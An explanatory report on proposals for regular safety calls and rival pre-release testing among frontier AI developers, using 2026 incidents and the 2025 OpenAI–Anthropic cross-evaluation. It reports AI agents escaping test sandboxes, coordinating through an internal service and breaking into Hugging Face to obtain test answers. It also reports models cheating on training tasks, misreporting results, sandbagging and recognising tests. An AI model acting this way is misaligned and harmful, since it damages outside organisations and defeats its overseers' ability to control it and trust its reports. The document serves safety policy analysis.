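# Regular safety calls among frontier AI developers and early access to unreleased models for rivals and governments

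## What has been proposed, and by whom?

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed safety calls and rival review for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. On regular safety calls, competing developers would tell one another about safety and security problems. Under rival review, which Musk calls peer review, each developer would give its competitors a week or two with a major new model before releasing it. Musk wants to include Chinese companies, and he wants governments to act only if a developer ignores a serious warning. He has a stake in the outcome because his rocket company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot and competes with the companies he wants on the calls.

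Separately, public bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute already test some models before release, with the developers' consent. Musk proposed review by rival developers largely as an alternative to having officials decide what is safe.

### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and China's DeepSeek. The boundary of the frontier moves with each new release, and different laws and agreements define it differently.

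An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model can continue almost any text well, then adjust them further until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Developers rarely release a model as soon as training ends. Staff first test what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether they can get around its refusals. They add safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They then test it again, sometimes with outsiders, before managers decide whether to launch it. These stages overlap, since a bad test result can send the model back for more training.

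This interval can last for months. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said he thought Anthropic had its Mythos model ready in February 2026, and that by July the company certainly had something much better that it could release at any time. He was guessing about a competitor, but his proposal concerns this same period, when a model is finished but hardly anyone outside the company can examine it.

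Outside testers usually work through an API, or application programming interface. The tester's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets the model's answer back, so the tester never has a copy of the model. The developer can record every request, limit the number of requests or cut off the tester's access. It also decides whether the model's safeguards are on or off during testing.

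If a rival finds a dangerous flaw in a model that customers reach only through an API, the developer can still patch the model or switch it off after launch. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone with the hardware can then "download, modify and deploy" the model, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) puts it. Axios was describing Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and which performed close to the best American models. Modifying a model can include training its refusals away. After an open-weight release, other people have copies that the developer can't patch or switch off, so a warning has to come before release to be of much use.

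### The July interview

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk at a Tesla factory in Texas. The magazine recorded the interview on 20 July and published it on 23 July, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Between those dates, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. The plan was therefore not a response to the breach, though both became public in the same week.

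Minton Beddoes had asked about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Musk said he had talked with Hassabis for a few hours before Hassabis published it, and had recommended a more immediate step, which was for the leading companies to meet or at least hold a call.

Reports differ on how often the call would take place because Musk gave two answers. He first said "once every few weeks", which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. About twelve minutes later in the same recording, he recommended an informal weekly or bi-weekly call. A summary accompanying The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a ten-minute cut of the interview, gives only the second answer. "Bi-weekly" can mean twice a week, but after "weekly" it more naturally means every two weeks. Musk evidently had a short, regular call in mind but had not settled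 how often it would happen.

In the same answer, Musk said that before a company released a model far more intelligent than any existing one, its competitors would have a chance to test it for harmful effects and recommend ways to deal with them. He spoke of a week or two for this, and at one point said that as little as a week would be enough. Minton Beddoes suggested that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would expect Musk to steal his ideas. Musk answered that nobody would hand over the AI and that competitors would only test it, through an API or something similar.

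He preferred competitors to officials on grounds of knowledge and motive. Someone in government without a deep technical understanding would struggle to know whether a model should go out, he said, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest". They understand the technology, and they have every reason to point out a rival's faults. (They also gain from a rival's delay, whether or not the fault is real.)

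Musk thought the arrangement should "probably" include the Chinese companies working at the frontier. The recording is less definite than the reports of it about what governments would do. Musk first said that if leading companies judged a new model very dangerous, they should inform the government. He then added that they should ask it to limit the release if the developer was taking no steps to address the danger. Either the American or the Chinese government might act. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the magazine's own write-up, describes the companies flagging risks to governments "in both Washington and Beijing". In the recording, Musk did not choose between warning both governments and warning only the one with power over the developer. If rivals warned both about an unreleased American model, Beijing would learn of a dangerous capability before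 the public did.

Musk offered one precedent. Minton Beddoes pointed out that the US government had already used the threat of export controls to prevent a wide release of Mythos, because it feared the model's use in cyberattacks. Musk agreed that the government should have such a power, but said that Amazon, rather than any official, had spotted the problem and called the White House. The case fits his plan imperfectly, because Amazon was not simply a competitor with a week's access. It trains its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

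Musk said all this should happen immediately, and called six months a long time, but he had barely begun to organise it. He said he had put the idea to Hassabis, and supposed he would also talk to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He has fought Altman in court over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, but was willing to talk to him too, saying "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

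### What Musk added in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to increase AI capability more slowly so that safety work could catch up (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He wanted third-party evaluators inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, coordination among developers in democratic countries and, eventually, a global agreement that included China. Musk responded, "Dario is right." Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported this as backing for a slowdown, which is how most people would have read it.

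Musk narrowed his endorsement of Amodei within days. Speaking by video to the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast, he explained that he had meant Amodei was right about the danger. Several reports date the talk to 15 September, but Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, places it on Monday the 14th. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk was not endorsing Amodei's whole programme of slowdown and regulation. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese report with an abridged transcript, he admitted that he had perhaps said more than he should, and that his attempt to clarify on X, his social network, drew much less attention. He still sounded more worried than in July, when he had resolved to "look on the bright side". Legum quotes him as now calling the danger "very significant at this point".

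He again proposed that rivals review each other's models, this time in more detail. Every AI company, he said, has a test harness, a set of tests for whether a model will help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, or will deliberately deceive. 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026) reports that he wanted each developer to open an API to the other companies before release so they could run the model through their own harnesses. The participants would be xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) names the same companies.

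Musk complained that developers currently assess their own models. He compared the developers to writers who proofread their own books and stop seeing the mistakes. According to 李, he also worried about overfitting, where a developer keeps tuning a model against the same tests and the model may end up passing them without being any safer.

The interviewers asked whether companies would use the testing to take one another's innovations. Musk thought such attempts would show up in the logs. A competitor might, for instance, try distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the model under test. That takes a great many requests, all of which pass through the developer's servers, and Musk expected the pattern to be easy to see. He also suggested making the test tools open source so that more companies could take part. This is hard to reconcile with his point about overfitting, because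 a developer can train against a public test as easily as against its own. Making the tools public but keeping the questions private might avoid this problem.

In July, the only step Musk described beyond the rivals' own warnings was an appeal to government. At the summit, 东方财富网 reports, he described a new sanction, in which competitors could publicly declare a release unsafe if its developer left a problem unresolved. He said that going ahead would then expose the developer to so much legal liability that the declaration would be binding in practice. He thought all of this could start at once without a new law, but said that more regulation might become necessary over time and that Congress might one day create a regulator. On both occasions he pointed to the film industry's ratings system as a model.

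He was also firmer about China, saying that the companies should perhaps reach some kind of deal with it under which leading developers in both countries would test one another's models. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, noted that experts thought Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI agreement when they met the following week. A deal between companies would be smaller, but it is unclear whether Musk meant companies or governments to sign it.

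### What the plan leaves open

Musk made his proposal in conversation, and it has the gaps one would expect.

The July and September versions of his proposal differ on which models rivals would test. In July he spoke of models far more intelligent than anything that already exists, which would exempt most releases. In the same interview he judged Kimi K3 to be close to Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, but still behind it. On a literal reading, then, no rival would have reviewed K3, an open-weight model that nobody can now withdraw. The September version refers simply to testing models before release, which could cover too many. Quiroz-Gutierrez counted new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within a single month. If all four had been subject to review, each company would have had to test three competitors' models that month while launching its own, and more if Meta or the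 Chinese developers had been included.

Testers could also be given API access with the safeguards on, to learn how well they hold, or with them off, to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Musk has not said which he wants, how many requests a tester could make, or whether testers would see the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The nearest precedent, which 东方财富网 mentions, is an August 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models through APIs, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both companies had already released the models, so the tests could not delay their launch.

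Musk also did not say who would settle disputes over test results. A competitor might report that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the developer might reply that the tester misread the answers or that a textbook contains the same information. In July Musk referred to "some of the leading companies" raising the alarm, but he did not say how many would have to agree. Every company with a vote would be a competitor of the one under review.

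His two appearances together suggest that, after a warning, the developer should first fix the problem, its rivals may go public if it does not, and a government may then restrict the release. He did not set a deadline for the fix, call for a second test to confirm it, or define "very dangerous". He approved of the pressure over Mythos but did not say what legal power a government would use.

### Who has agreed to it

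By mid-September 2026 no developer had accepted review by rivals, and no acceptance has come to light since. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting independent evaluators with "employee-like access", but these would be third parties with no model of their own to sell. They would also see far more of a company's work than a competitor could through an API. Grech reports that, two days after the essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump was attacking the idea of slowing down, which Musk's plan does not require.

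When Musk described the plan to The Economist, he did not offer to go first by opening SpaceXAI's next model to competitors. Nothing in the plan would prevent a company from starting alone.

### Talking, testing by rivals and testing by governments

On a safety call, a developer shares what it already knows and is willing to disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already do something similar through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where they share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the members do not show one another unreleased models, and that xAI is not a member. Much of what Musk's call would add is therefore the participation of xAI and the Chinese companies.

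Rival review could reveal problems that the developer missed or preferred not to mention, because someone else chooses the tests. It has greater drawbacks for the developer than a call does, because competitors learn what a model can do before customers see it, and they may object to its release.

Government testing also gives outsiders access to an unreleased model, but government testers don't sell competing products and may know things about subjects such as weapons that no company does. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government voluntary oversight of unreleased models. Later that month OpenAI said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, and described this as a short-term step. The preview may not have included testing by officials, since a company can brief them on a model's capabilities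 without letting them test it.

A company can hold regular safety calls, give rivals early access to its models, or give governments early access without doing the other two. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI was sharing threat information with its competitors and previewing models for the government, but no competitor was testing OpenAI's models before release.

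## What would developers tell one another on a safety call?

Developers on a safety call would mostly discuss flaws in their safeguards, attacks on their systems and tests that went wrong. Six American companies already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic, both members, disclosed serious failures in their own testing in July 2026. Those failures are the best available guide to what a regular call would add.

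### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers particular to frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three subjects:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.
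- Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how they went about it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could do harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating without human direction.

Under the terms in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), a member that receives information may use it only for safety and security. For example, it could turn a rival's list of jailbreaks into a new test or train its own model to resist them, but it could not use the list to build a better product.

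The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed little about how companies pass warnings to one another. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the Forum keeps a private channel for these warnings. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential and comply with competition law. It does not specify whether members post to a shared database, write to one another or meet, or how quickly they must pass on a warning.

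Members have exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the same update. The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. It says the exchange has made members' models safer, but it has not published an example of a danger averted or a count of the items shared, so outsiders can't tell how often members warn one another.

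In a better-documented use of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information to catch Chinese competitors distilling their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Rivals will evidently cooperate against a common threat to their business. But some of the Chinese developers Musk would invite to the call may be the companies the Forum's members are trying to catch.

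Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another about what an unreleased model has learned to do, but they do not share the model itself. There is no sign that SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer has joined since Musk's interview. As of 10 September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page announced no new member after Amazon and Meta. In February the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but did not name any. Full membership requires a track record of safety, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member company has one executive on the board, so SpaceXAI would probably have to satisfy its competitors to get in.

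Other groups have formed since July, but none includes all the companies Musk named. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Nvidia had by then launched a security alliance without any of those three (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). SpaceXAI did sign a White House accord on 29 September alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #83*) describe as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices.

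### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The models were working as agents that could run programs and act on the results. They found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

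The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get round OpenAI's controls and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of it |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, shuts it down and reports a flaw to its maker | OpenAI and the maker |
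| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests; agents reach the internet again the next day | OpenAI does not notice the escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but nobody has identified the models |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company sees the connection |
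| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had told the police but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI (2026) identified the model five days later. The public did not learn about the June and early July alerts until August, from the technical report and coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

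OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during an exercise. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

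The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In the most serious, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real computers downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

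### What a call could have changed

A call every two weeks would have fallen at least once between the alert of 27 June and the break-in on 11 July, but it probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's staff had just decided that the alert was no reason to stop the test, so they would hardly have raised it with competitors. The takeover they found on 5 July was plainly serious, and they found it six days before the break-in. A weekly call would very likely have fallen within those six days, while a call every two weeks would have had slightly less than an even chance of doing so.

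Even then, someone on the call would have needed to understand what had happened. The agents had been leaving messages for one another on the internal software service, and OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time why this mattered. A chief executive joining the call that week might honestly have reported a software fault that had already been fixed.

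But if OpenAI had told the other developers on 6 July that its models were getting out of their test environment, Anthropic could have notified the organisations its own models had attacked about two weeks sooner. It notified them six days after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, and at the same speed it would have done so on 12 July. Anthropic attributes its review to that disclosure and does not mention a warning through the Forum, although both companies were members.

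Hugging Face would have gained less, because it does not train frontier models and so would not have been on the call. Competitors might have asked OpenAI whether it was wise to resume testing on 7 July, but they could not have stopped it, and OpenAI evidently believed its repairs were good enough.

From 16 to 20 July, the companies needed a faster way to share information than a meeting. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but no suspect, and OpenAI didn't know that the agents responsible were running on its own computers. Those agents were still active inside OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they took over more of it. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found and reported that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 16 July, a way to send it to every frontier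 developer might have let OpenAI recognise it within hours.

Hugging Face also needed help from developers that couldn't wait until the next call. Its staff tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. With an emergency contact at each developer, they might have got an exemption the same day. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

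OpenAI made its public announcement only after its models had broken into another company. It had not published anything about the escapes in May or the takeover in early July, when a warning would have been more useful. The details were also slow to come. On 29 July Fortune (2026) was still reporting pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to share what it had learned. These delays weaken the objection that public disclosure worked perfectly well without a call, even though Anthropic began checking within two days of the announcement.

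The companies were also separately learning similar lessons about training. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a task that it could not complete without internet access, and the agent tried to break out. In April Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported this publicly on 31 August and added that such tasks contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. In April Anthropic knew of no victim and had little reason to publish, but a competitor could have used the information immediately.

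A competitor can use such details to test its own models, as Anthropic has already done. It built simulations based partly on OpenAI's published account of the breach and ran several of its models through them. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks where it could cheat tried to break out and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

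Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that critics blame many of the recent incidents on the companies' own poor security. If the critics are right, the case for a safety call is stronger, because a developer that hears about a competitor's open internet connection can check its own systems that afternoon.

### Why pilots and banks report

Fifty years ago, airlines did not reliably tell one another about near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

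The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts can phone a pilot with questions before they strip out names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database. Besides improving safety, reporting can protect the pilots themselves, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

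Banks have a different selfish reason to warn one another about cyberattacks. A method that works against one bank will probably work against the next, so a bank that sends a warning this month may well need one next month. In 1999 the American financial industry set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which members share these warnings. Banks still hesitate to report a successful attack because customers, regulators or people suing the bank might find out, so FS-ISAC lets members submit information anonymously.

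AI developers are in the banks' position when an outsider attacks them or finds a jailbreak that works on everyone's models. They are much more like the pilot when their own model has broken into someone's network. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies will withhold information if they expect disclosure to bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. They will also share less if telling one another about an incident obliges them to file an official report.

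Aviation's remedies would only partly work for AI developers. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but with eight companies on a call, a description of the model would usually reveal who made it. Competitors also can't waive one another's fines. They can promise not to use a disclosure in their advertising or leak it to the press, and they can exclude a company that breaks the promise. This is a weaker incentive than the FAA's, which suggests that a call would work best at first for reporting outside attacks, since companies could do so without admitting wrongdoing.

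### How a call might work

Musk imagined the companies' leaders talking. Chief executives can immediately stop a test or delay a launch, but in OpenAI's case the incident responders and a research team knew the most. Each company would do better to send its heads of security and model testing, with authority to pause a test without asking first. Outside testing firms should join when the problem is in their systems. Anthropic's incidents happened in Irregular's environment, and if a firm tests models for several developers, a mistake in its setup could affect them all.

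A larger group would catch more problems but speak less freely. The six existing members could start by adding SpaceXAI, under the Forum's plan to share information with non-members. Chinese developers could begin by exchanging warnings that everyone would want and few would mind sharing, such as news of an attack in progress. The Forum's members would presumably keep their work against distillation on a separate channel.

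A call every two weeks is reasonable. A weekly call would catch more, as the dates in July show, but senior people stop attending meetings where nothing happens. The interval also matters less if companies can share urgent news between calls. On every call, a company with nothing to report should have to say so, because a manager would be more reluctant to make a false statement to seven competitors than to stay quiet.

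The companies would need to agree in advance on what to report, because people under pressure tend to decide that a problem is minor. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff used their judgment and let the test continue. A rule covering any model that reaches a network it was supposed to stay off would have left them less room. These deadlines would be one way to start:

| Event | Example from 2026 | When to tell the others |
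|---|---|---|
| A model has entered an outsider's systems | The Hugging Face breach | Immediately, after telling the victim |
| A model has escaped from a test, with no known victim | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May | Within a day |
| A jailbreak is likely to work on several companies' models | The jailbreak collections that Forum members share | Within a few days |
| A flaw in training encourages cheating | The faulty tasks Anthropic found in April | On the next call |

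Broad reporting rules can bury important warnings under trivial ones. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found various errors in how it had set up its sandboxes, none of which had let a model compromise an outside system. Companies could save errors like these for the regular call and describe them in batches. For urgent events, the first message should contain only what the company has seen, when it saw it and which systems are involved. The Forum warns that deadlines will produce unreliable reports if they assume the investigation is finished, and OpenAI published its technical report about five weeks after its first announcement. The calls would not replace legal reporting duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under European law.

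Each item also needs a label showing who may see it. Cybersecurity teams, including those at banks, use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information can go to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the sender adds the word "strict". Green information can circulate within the wider professional community, and anyone may publish information marked clear. In July, OpenAI could have marked the stolen credentials red, the fact of the escape amber and its advice on securing tests green. In March 2025 the Forum proposed a similar system for biology test results, with one tier for the public, one for trusted experts and one for results that stay inside the company.

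The group would have to decide how much to write down. A full transcript would make lawyers nervous and participants guarded, since a court or regulator might demand it. With no record, a company could later deny having received a warning. A sensible compromise is a short log giving the date, the event, the label, and who agreed to do what. The Forum could keep the log, because it already handles confidential material for six of the likely participants.

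The log would also let participants follow up. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but no company has to answer a public appeal. On a call two weeks later, the chair could have asked each company whether it had done a review, how many test runs it had checked and what it had found. Every call could start with the unfinished items from the previous one.

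Finally, the companies would need a standing channel for urgent warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday, so an email address checked only during office hours would not have been enough. Each developer would need a person on duty at all times who could find out whether its models were responsible and shut down a test if they were. Outsiders such as Hugging Face should be able to use the channel too, because a victim may see an attack before the developer does.

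A central desk might be too expensive for the Forum, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Staffing one seat day and night takes about five full-time employees. But the companies already have security staff on call and could take turns running the desk. They could test the arrangement by sending an unannounced message at three in the morning and timing the replies.

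## What can a rival find in a week or two of testing?

A competitor with a week's access would probably find weak safeguards and common kinds of bad behaviour but miss anything that happens only once in ten thousand tasks. A model that recognises tests might also behave better for the tester than it later does for customers. How much the tester finds depends largely on what the developer lets it do and how many trials the developer's servers can run at once.

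### The 2025 exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests, but kept the refusals it had trained into its models.

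According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, testing ran through June and early July, much longer than Musk's week or two. Both companies published their results on 27 August, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

These were OpenAI's main results. The figures for scheming, which means deceiving or working against the people in charge, come from Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

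| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Jailbreaks | Refuse 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Models that reason before answering mostly held firm; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
| Factual questions, with no web browsing | Answer correctly or decline | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less and made more errors |
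| Scheming | Stay honest in 13 staged tasks with conflicting goals | Average rates below 25%; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic tested how OpenAI's models handled flattery, misuse, sabotage and threats to their own survival. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. A competitor using its own tests could therefore find harmful behaviour in models that OpenAI had already tested and released.

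### Would a rival's tests catch what the developer missed?

Musk expects outside tests to catch faults that a developer has overlooked, or has trained its model to hide from familiar tests. Anthropic made a similar point after the exercise, saying in a quote published by VentureBeat that there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any one research team to explore. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also argues that testing across companies avoids blind spots specific to one company, and cites the 2025 exercise.

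OpenAI reported more modest benefits. It had already found internally that its reasoning models were more robust, and Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on. The clearest addition was a set of unusual scenarios, including some on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI had little reason to publicise what a competitor had found that it had missed, so its account may understate the benefit. Still, the exercise is better evidence that a rival can confirm a known problem than that it will discover a new one.

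A rival's tests also reflect the faults of its own models. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which human testers had led OpenAI's models to break their instructions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the testers had aimed the conversations at its own models. A new model could pass such a test because it has different weaknesses. Reviews by several competitors would reduce this problem.

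Testing an unfamiliar model can also produce false alarms. OpenAI's automatic grader for the jailbreak answers tended to misread polite or indirect refusals. In one case, a user posing as a bigoted landlord asked what to tell unwanted tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen applicants, and the grader marked this as a failure. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models. If OpenAI had reported the raw scores in a review of an unreleased model, it would have raised an alarm caused largely by its own grader's errors.

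So reviewers have to spend part of any review period reading transcripts, and even careful readers can misjudge them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2. The model's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first blamed the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

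Musk's point about training to the test has a further difficulty. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A rival's private questions avoid this the first time. But the rival has to send them through the developer's API, and the developer can keep a copy, so they are no longer private by the next release. Each competitor would need new questions for every review, or a binding promise that nobody would train on the old ones.

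OpenAI called running the 2025 tests broadly straightforward, although it had to leave some out because the two companies structure their models' instructions differently. A shared format would give a reviewer days more to study the transcripts.

### What each level of access reveals

Musk suggested an API "or something similar", which covers a wide range. The levels below run from the least access to the most.

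| Access | What the tester can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send requests as a customer would | Jailbreaks and harmful answers that get past all the safeguards |
| API with safeguards removed | Ask dangerous questions without a filter blocking the answer | What the model could do for someone who had beaten the safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes before it answers | Signs that it recognises a test, intends to deceive or is holding back |
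| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | How easily its refusals come off, and abilities that prompts fail to bring out |
| Weights | Run the model independently, and inspect or alter its internal workings | Awareness of a test that the model never puts into words |

A week of ordinary API access is enough for a serious attack on the safeguards. The UK government reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request, within minutes on one generation of models and after several hours on a later one. They found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The testers were specialists, but frontier developers employ people who do the same job.

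When a model's safety filters are on, a tester who gets no answer can't tell whether the model couldn't help or was stopped from helping. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, with looser ones for approved customers. A rival that tested only Fable would learn how well the safeguards work, but much less about what the model could do if they failed. Even with the filters off, the model may still refuse, and the developer would then have to supply a version with less refusal training.

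Reasoning traces help to explain a failure. In one of OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to trick it into revealing a password, then revealed it anyway. A tester who saw only the answer would naturally assume that the trick had fooled the model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, comes from reading traces.

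*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Developers may also be reluctant to show a competitor a model's detailed reasoning, because it is useful training material.

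Fine-tuning matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. The developer can run the training on its own servers with examples the rival supplies, so the rival never needs a copy of the model. Preparing the examples, training and testing again could easily fill a week. If customers will only reach the model through an API and can't retrain it, the time is probably better spent looking for jailbreaks.

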